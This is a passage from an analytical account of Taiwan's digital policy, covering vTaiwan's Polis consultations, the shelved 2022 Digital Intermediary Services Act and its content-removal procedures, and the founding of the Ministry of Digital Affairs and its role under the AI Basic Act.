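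*Sorting a Public?*, a study of the daily data from this consultation, criticises the division into two camps. The comments and voting patterns suggested more varied positions, which the software could not detect because it used only the votes. This criticism is fair, but the divide was at least partly real. Attitudes to Uber explained 22 percent of the variation in votes. The next pattern, which had more to do with regulation in general, explained 6.2 percent, so most of the variation fitted neither.

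The two groups agreed that regulation should be fair, but they still disagreed on whether Uber was already regulated enough. The demand for insurance was more useful to officials because it was specific enough for a ministry to write into a rule.

Join, which also used Polis, had a similar result in a 2018 debate on caning people for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, and the statements with the broadest support were about preventing these crimes, for instance with alcohol locks in cars. MIT Technology Review took this as a sign that caning had been the wrong question, but the petition was about caning, and people still disagreed about it.

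Officials from the transport ministry and the tax administration attended the Uber meeting in August, and for several of them it was the first event of this kind. Uber had published its own interpretation of the survey, reporting that 81 percent of people who had used the service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34 percent of those who had not. Uber concluded that it needed to explain its safety measures better. The gap may also have arisen because people who thought Uber unsafe had never tried it.

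Tang took the seven statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. MIT Technology Review reports that the government then adopted regulations along the same lines, while the Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a draft bill and says many of its proposals passed. Neither compares the final rules with the seven statements. The consultation clearly gave officials an agenda, but it is harder to say how much it changed the law.

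### The mask map

The government's cooperation with g0v went beyond public consultation. Masks began to run short in Taiwan in late January 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Howard Wu and other programmers used open government data to build a map of where masks were still available. Tang and Weyl credit the map with helping Taiwan reach widespread mask use by mid-February.

The government published useful data, and volunteers turned it into a service within weeks, without anyone needing to reach a consensus. Tang and Weyl do not estimate how many more people wore masks because of the map. They also attribute Taiwan's low death rate to its travel restrictions, its island location and a vice-president who was an epidemiologist.

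### What vTaiwan achieved

Tang and Weyl report that vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak and discussed 28 issues, 80 percent of which led to legislative action. The user figure is probably a loose count. That averages about 7,000 people per issue, but even the highest estimate for the Uber case is around 4,500, and only about 450 people took part in a 2016 consultation on online alcohol sales.

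The 80 percent figure goes back at least to vTaiwan's website, which counted 26 cases by February 2018 and claimed "some decisive government action" in 80 percent of them. Government action is a broader category than legislation. Later writers made the claim stronger still. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, as many as the cases it had discussed.

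The alcohol case shows why the wording matters. The finance ministry had spent about four years trying to agree on rules to keep children from buying alcohol online. The vTaiwan participants settled on a short list of sellers, payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores, and within weeks the government sent parliament a draft bill. The new administration withdrew all pending bills after taking office in May 2016, and this one never became law. The case could count as a success for the consultation, but it gave Taiwan no new rules on alcohol sales.

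Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018 because the government did not have to follow its results. He later said that it had not been used for any major decision since that year and that legislators did not take it seriously. Noveck, who studies public participation in lawmaking, had earlier praised vTaiwan, but in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* she quotes Hsu and largely agrees with him. She points out that Madrid's platform did much worse, producing one policy from 28,000 proposals.

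Other critics wanted vTaiwan to take on bigger subjects. Kao Chia-liang, a co-founder of g0v, argued that the government should have used it for pension and labour reform. He warned that if officials ignored its recommendations, people would see the process as "openwashing", a show of transparency. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said vTaiwan was not a high priority for the government and had at times nearly ended.

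Tang's account from January 2020 confirms part of this. The number of vTaiwan cases had hardly changed since 2018, and the current case, on electric scooters, had led to an agreement among the parties but no regulation. But Tang said the work had moved elsewhere. The participation officers had handled 60 cases with a similar method, and the sandboxes for financial technology and self-driving vehicles had grown out of vTaiwan. Tang also saw vTaiwan as a way to explore a new subject before politicians formed a view, and wanted to leave the decisions to parliament.

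This is a good answer to the charge that consultation had stopped, but a weaker one to Hsu's complaint about major decisions. Tax software and hiking permits, another of the officers' subjects, are worth fixing but rarely cause national disputes. The move also gave officials more control over which questions the public could discuss in depth. The pandemic then weakened vTaiwan further by interrupting the meetings it depended on. In *Conversation Networks*, Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) consider these facilitated discussions to be as vital to the process as Polis.

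### Consultation on AI

Little of this activity clearly concerned AI policy before 2022. The strongest link is the law on unmanned vehicles, if Tang is right that its sandbox came out of vTaiwan. Tang and Weyl also list AI regulation among vTaiwan's subjects, but they give no date or result. It is unclear whether the government asked the public to comment on the Action Plan or the 2019 guidelines.

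Public discussion of AI became more common after ChatGPT, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs later held citizen assemblies on the subject. In December 2024 vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet addresses, held a roundtable to gather views for the planned AI Basic Act. Yang and Bachmann describe how the organisers used Polis to find points of disagreement and then tracked how participants' opinions shifted as they talked. Their study appeared ten months before parliament passed the Act, so they could not test whether the discussion changed the law.

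## The shelved platform bill and the new digital ministry, 2022

In June 2022, the NCC proposed rules for online platforms that, unlike the results of vTaiwan and Join, would have been binding, with fines for companies that broke them. The regulator dropped the proposal ten weeks later, after a public outcry. The government had opened a Ministry of Digital Affairs under Audrey Tang on 27 August.

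Both the bill and the ministry followed from laws that parliament passed on 28 December 2021. Shan (2021) reported in *NCC bill aims to protect Internet users* that one law put the NCC in charge of internet policy, a rating system for online content and oversight of online platforms. Others created the ministry, which would handle digital industry, infrastructure and cybersecurity. Broadly, parliament left questions about online speech to an independent regulator and made a minister responsible for promoting industry.

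### From 29 articles to 58

The NCC had wanted a general law for the internet since 2016. The government sent a Digital Communications Act to parliament in November 2017, apparently the same bill that would have obliged officials to respond to vTaiwan. Platforms liked it. The Asia Internet Coalition, whose members included Google, Facebook and Line, wrote in a letter to the Taipei Times (2018) that the original bill followed the Manila Principles, standards that protect platforms from liability for what their users post. The coalition was worried about amendments the cabinet was discussing.

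A parliamentary committee gave the bill preliminary approval in 2018, but it stalled because lawmakers wanted it to protect free speech and follow the principles of internet governance, according to the Taipei Times (2021). They also wanted action against false information, much of it from Chinese websites, according to the legal briefing *Digital Intermediary Services Act draft put on hold*. The NCC reworked the bill on the model of the European Union's Digital Services Act and published it on 29 June 2022 as the draft Digital Intermediary Services Act (DISA). *The NCC announced a bill of the Digital Intermediary Service Act* (2022), a bulletin from the law firm Lee and Li, notes that the bill had grown from 29 articles to 58. Ten of them dealt with penalties.

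### Duties for each type of service

The NCC's draft added duties in steps, so a large platform had to meet all the requirements below.

| Type of service | Examples | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediaries | Internet providers, messaging services such as Line | Name a representative in Taiwan if based abroad; publish terms of use; report yearly on content moderation |
| Hosting services | Dropbox, Google Drive | Let anyone report illegal content; give users reasons for removals |
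| Online platforms | Forums, online marketplaces | Offer free appeals; check sellers' identities; label advertisements |
| Designated platforms, with at least 2.3 million users in Taiwan | YouTube, Facebook, Dcard | Assess and reduce risks every year; accept outside audits; explain recommendations |

In return, a company would not be liable for its users' illegal content if it did not know about the content and acted at once when it found out. It would have no general duty to monitor what people posted.

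Some of these duties concerned algorithms. Platforms would have to show, beside each advertisement, who the advertiser was and the main criteria for choosing who saw it. The largest platforms would also have to explain how their systems recommended content and offer at least one option not based on a profile of the user. Their yearly risk assessments would have to cover the effects of these systems on matters such as elections, public health and children. The NCC's notes to the draft describe the algorithms used in content moderation as AI systems. The bill would have set binding rules for AI in everyday use, which neither the 2018 vehicle law nor the 2019 research guidelines did.

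A designated platform that failed to assess its risks or explain its recommendations could be fined up to NT$10 million (about US$336,000). The draft set no fine for failing to offer recommendations without profiling. The European law allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Google or Meta would be billions of dollars.

### What would happen to a disputed post

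Suppose that during an epidemic someone wrote on Facebook that a certain market was the source of an outbreak, and the health ministry believed this was false. The NCC listed the law on communicable diseases among the laws that already prohibit some kinds of false information, so the ministry could apply to a district court for an information restriction order. The ministry would have to identify the post, the law it broke and the reasons for restricting it.

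Once Facebook received a copy of the application, the law would treat the company as knowing about the post. If Facebook left it up and a court later found it illegal, the company could lose its protection from liability. Facebook would have a reason to delete the post before a judge had considered the case. A complaint from any user who gave a name, an email address and supporting evidence would have the same effect.

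While the court was considering the case, the ministry could order Facebook, without a judge's approval, to attach a warning label for up to 30 days if it considered the post both false and illegal. The draft encouraged the ministry to consult an independent fact-checking organisation first but did not require it to. The ministry could not order a second label over the same matter.

Before deciding, the court had to let the person who wrote the post respond. It could then order Facebook to delete the post, restrict access to it or take another measure, such as closing an account. An appeal would not suspend the order.

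If a delay threatened serious and irreparable harm to the public interest, the ministry could request an emergency order, and the court had to grant or refuse it within 48 hours. The ministry had to give evidence of the urgency, and the order would lapse when the court decided the ordinary application. Even so, the writer would have had very little time to prepare a reply.

Facebook would pay only NT$50,000 to NT$500,000 for ignoring a label or an order, but if it still refused in a serious case, officials could, as a last resort, tell internet providers to block the service. In its notes, the NCC mentioned blocking for companies that disobeyed a court or failed to name a representative, but the article itself also covered companies that ignored a warning label. Officials could therefore, in principle, have a platform blocked in a dispute that no court had decided.

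### How far the draft followed the EU

Most of the duties in the table came from the Digital Services Act. The NCC also based its threshold for large platforms on the European one, which is 45 million users. Each threshold equals about 10 percent of the respective population.

Under DISA's removal procedure, agencies had to go to court. The European law sets rules for how platforms handle orders from a national "judicial or administrative authority", as quoted in legalblog.ie's *Intermediaries' Liability*, but leaves the power to issue them to other laws. A European agency may therefore be able to order a removal without a judge. The advantage of DISA's procedure was limited because agencies in Taiwan could still issue removal orders under other laws, which DISA left in place.

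The NCC modelled its court orders on Britain's online safety bill. Chiu Hsien-chih of the New Power Party, a small opposition party, objected that the British bill had no 48-hour deadline and set stricter conditions for an order, the Taipei Times reported. He added that the European law aims to help users judge what they read and does not make platforms attach labels at an agency's request. He was right about the labels, which were the most troubling part of the procedure. But he said they could be applied to content that was unsubstantiated or illegal, when the draft allowed them only for content that was both false and illegal.

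The draft also provided for a new foundation, which has no equivalent in the Digital Services Act. The NCC would give it an initial NT$2.5 billion. The foundation would write model codes of conduct for platforms, encourage better online news, do research and pass on urgent removal orders. Its board would have 5 to 15 members from government agencies, universities, the professions, industry and civic groups.

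*Taiwan's Participatory Plans for Platform Governance* (2023), an article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, presents the foundation as the bill's most valuable idea because it would have given citizens a lasting part in writing rules for platforms. The draft, however, reserved no board seats for civic groups, and the NCC would have set the rules for appointing the board and approved the foundation's operating rules. The foundation would also have depended on yearly contributions from ministries for some of its income. Tsai Pi-ru, a legislator from the Taiwan People's Party, objected to giving public power to an organisation outside the political system. The NCC's notes did allow agencies to delegate official powers to the foundation.

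### Objections and support

The Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, said the draft would turn Taiwan into an autocratic state, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Others called it "internet martial law", and people on social media joked that their comments had been "deleted for violating DISA". Chiu reminded President Tsai Ing-wen that in 2013, when she was in opposition, she had warned against letting officials use unclear laws to restrict people online.

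The charge of autocracy was exaggerated, because a judge had to approve a removal order under DISA. The more serious problem was that a platform had reasons to remove a post before the judge decided. Users could appeal a platform's decision, but a correction that arrived weeks later would have helped little during an election or an epidemic.

Critics also objected that the bill's scope was unclear. Online shops feared that it would cover them, and small forums did not know which duties they would have to meet. Hioe explained in the magazine New Bloom that PTT, one of Taiwan's largest forums, depends on volunteer moderators and has no clear legal form. PTT and the gaming forum Bahamut both opposed the bill. Some of their fears went beyond the text, because the draft did not require them to check every post for illegal content. It also exempted small services from many of the duties, but the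 NCC would decide later which services counted as small. Even a small forum would have needed a system for handling complaints.

An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2022) warned that the law might hamper Taiwan's digital industry without restraining the global companies it targeted. It also called the lack of online regulation a problem, and this combination of views was common. In *The Shared Challenge of Regulating Online Platforms*, Lin and Yang opposed the draft as lawyers concerned with civil rights but accepted that platforms had done real harm and had little reason to stop profitable disinformation on their own.

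The NCC argued that fraud, false information and the sharing of intimate photos without consent had hurt many people, especially women and children. Katherine Chen, a former NCC commissioner who sat on Meta's oversight board, called the plan "a big step forward" in the Taipei Times and expected it to encourage self-regulation, but she doubted that the NCC could verify the companies' reports. Chiang Ya-chi, a technology law specialist, welcomed the greater transparency but warned that officials would struggle to tell disinformation from opinion.

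Lin and Yang cite a survey, without naming the pollster, in which 57.1 percent of respondents opposed DISA's approach to illegal online content and 27.7 percent supported it. On 31 August, PTS's *Poll Shows Opposition to Controversial Digital Law* reported another poll, in which more than 60 percent opposed including social media and giving the government greater oversight. A KMT legislator chaired the foundation behind that poll. Its question also seems to have combined two issues, so people who wanted stricter duties for Facebook but no new powers for ministries had no good answer. Opposition was probably widespread, but neither poll shows which parts of the bill people would have kept.

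### Withdrawn or suspended

On 18 August, PTT and Bahamut spoke against the draft at an NCC information session. The next day the NCC postponed the public hearing it had planned for 25 August. Premier Su Tseng-chang announced a temporary suspension, according to Hioe, even though the NCC was supposed to be independent of the cabinet.

Later accounts disagree about whether the NCC withdrew the draft. Lin and Yang write that it did, while the Verfassungsblog article uses "suspended" in the main text and "withdrew" in a footnote. The NCC denied withdrawing it. On 21 August it said there was "no need to withdraw" a text that its commissioners had not finalised and that had not reached the cabinet or parliament, the Taipei Times reported. It also offered to reduce the duties for small and non-profit services.

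On 7 September the NCC's spokesman, Wong Po-tsung, said there was no timeline for a new bill, according to Focus Taiwan's *'No timeline' for reintroducing bill on regulating internet content* (2022). The draft was "back to square one", and staff had sorted the comments into 22 main issues and about 80 smaller ones. Some people thought the bill had hurt the ruling party in the local elections that followed. In early December, the NCC's chairman ruled out a new version for 2023. He told legislators he would not push the bill without public agreement, the Taipei Times reported.

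Officials continued to demand that platforms remove content after DISA was dropped. AmCham Taiwan's *How Taiwan's Tobacco Law Sparked a Debate on Internet Freedom* (2025) describes complaints that the tobacco law gives platforms about 24 hours to remove content and that they can be fined even if they comply. The Open Culture Foundation, a digital rights group, told AmCham that Taiwan's rules on user content are fragmented and leave officials without clear principles for demanding removals. DISA would have left those rules in place but given platforms general protection from liability and users a right of appeal.

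The government continued to divide the work among ministries. In June 2025 the National Communications Commission (NCC, 2025) circulated a revised list that made the interior ministry responsible for dating services and the Highway Bureau responsible for food delivery platforms. In January 2026 the NCC issued guidelines on transparency and user complaints, two subjects that DISA had covered. It planned to assess YouTube, Facebook, Line, TikTok and Dcard that year, but the Taipei Times reported that platforms would face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. By then the NCC had been unable to rule on any case for ten months because it had three commissioners and needed four.

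### Building the digital ministry

Tsai Ing-wen announced plans for a digital ministry in her inauguration speech of May 2020. The cabinet sent the bill to create it to parliament in March 2021 and set up a preparatory team that May, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *History*. Parliament passed the laws creating the ministry in December 2021. It opened on 27 August 2022, eight days after the NCC postponed its hearing on DISA. Tang, previously a minister without portfolio, became its head.

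Much of the ministry came from existing agencies. It took over the transport ministry's telecommunications work, part of the NCC's work, and digital work from the National Development Council, which ran Join. A notice from the Executive Yuan (2022) transferred many of the NCC's powers under the telecommunications law but left it in charge of matters such as radio interference. The ministry also replaced the cabinet's own cybersecurity department in coordinating the protection of government systems and important infrastructure. The economics ministry gave up its role in developing the cybersecurity industry.

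The Ministry of Digital Affairs' founding law (2022) created two administrations under it. The Administration for Digital Industries supports companies and trains workers, while the Administration for Cyber Security sets security policy, runs exercises and inspects how well agencies protect their systems. The ministry itself handles digital infrastructure, open data and the government's online services.

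The law let the ministry hire up to 100 specialists on contract, and a separate law allowed the Administration for Digital Industries another 100. The stated reason was the rapid development of digital technology. Contracts made it easier to recruit engineers who had never taken the civil service examination. They also gave the ministry's leaders more freedom in hiring, so fairness depended more on their judgement.

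Supporters hoped the ministry would solve a coordination problem. According to Lee and Li's *Organization Act for Ministry of Digital Development Cleared Legislative Floor in Taiwan*, no agency had been willing to take charge of matters affecting the whole digital industry. The ministry brought several offices together, but important subjects remained outside it. The National Science and Technology Council, the successor to MOST, funded research. The ministry's founding law listed data governance among its tasks, but not personal data protection.

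Online content also remained outside the new ministry's remit. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that lawmakers had asked in May 2021 how the NCC's work would change when the ministry opened, and that the NCC waited for an answer before it finished its platform bill. In November 2022 Tang told a telecommunications society that the NCC would keep the oversight of internet communications, along with questions that needed independent judgement, according to a transcript on archive.tw. This made sense, because a cabinet minister who promotes platforms should not also decide which posts are illegal. But without DISA the NCC had a new internet department and no new law for it to enforce. Wong said in September that it would offer platforms guidance and work with other agencies.

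Tang later said in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that the ministry would soon supervise online advertising platforms, including Facebook, Google and TikTok. Advertisers would have to prove their identity with a digital signature, which would make it harder to use a famous person's name in a fraudulent advertisement. DISA would have made platforms disclose their advertisers' identities, so part of its purpose survived in this measure against impersonation.

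### The ministry's role in AI

The ministry did not start as an AI regulator, and its founding law does not mention AI. The law for the Administration for Digital Industries mentions AI once, alongside big data and the platform economy, as a field where the administration should guide and reward innovation. This continued the Action Plan's approach of funding AI without regulating it.

The ministry gained a larger role through the AI Basic Act. The National Science and Technology Council published a draft in July 2024, and the ministry took over the legislative work in 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. At the same time, it began work on a framework for classifying AI systems by risk. If other ministries base their rules on those categories, its officials will influence which systems face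 stricter requirements. The ministry still promotes the AI industry, and it now also helps judge how risky that industry's products are.
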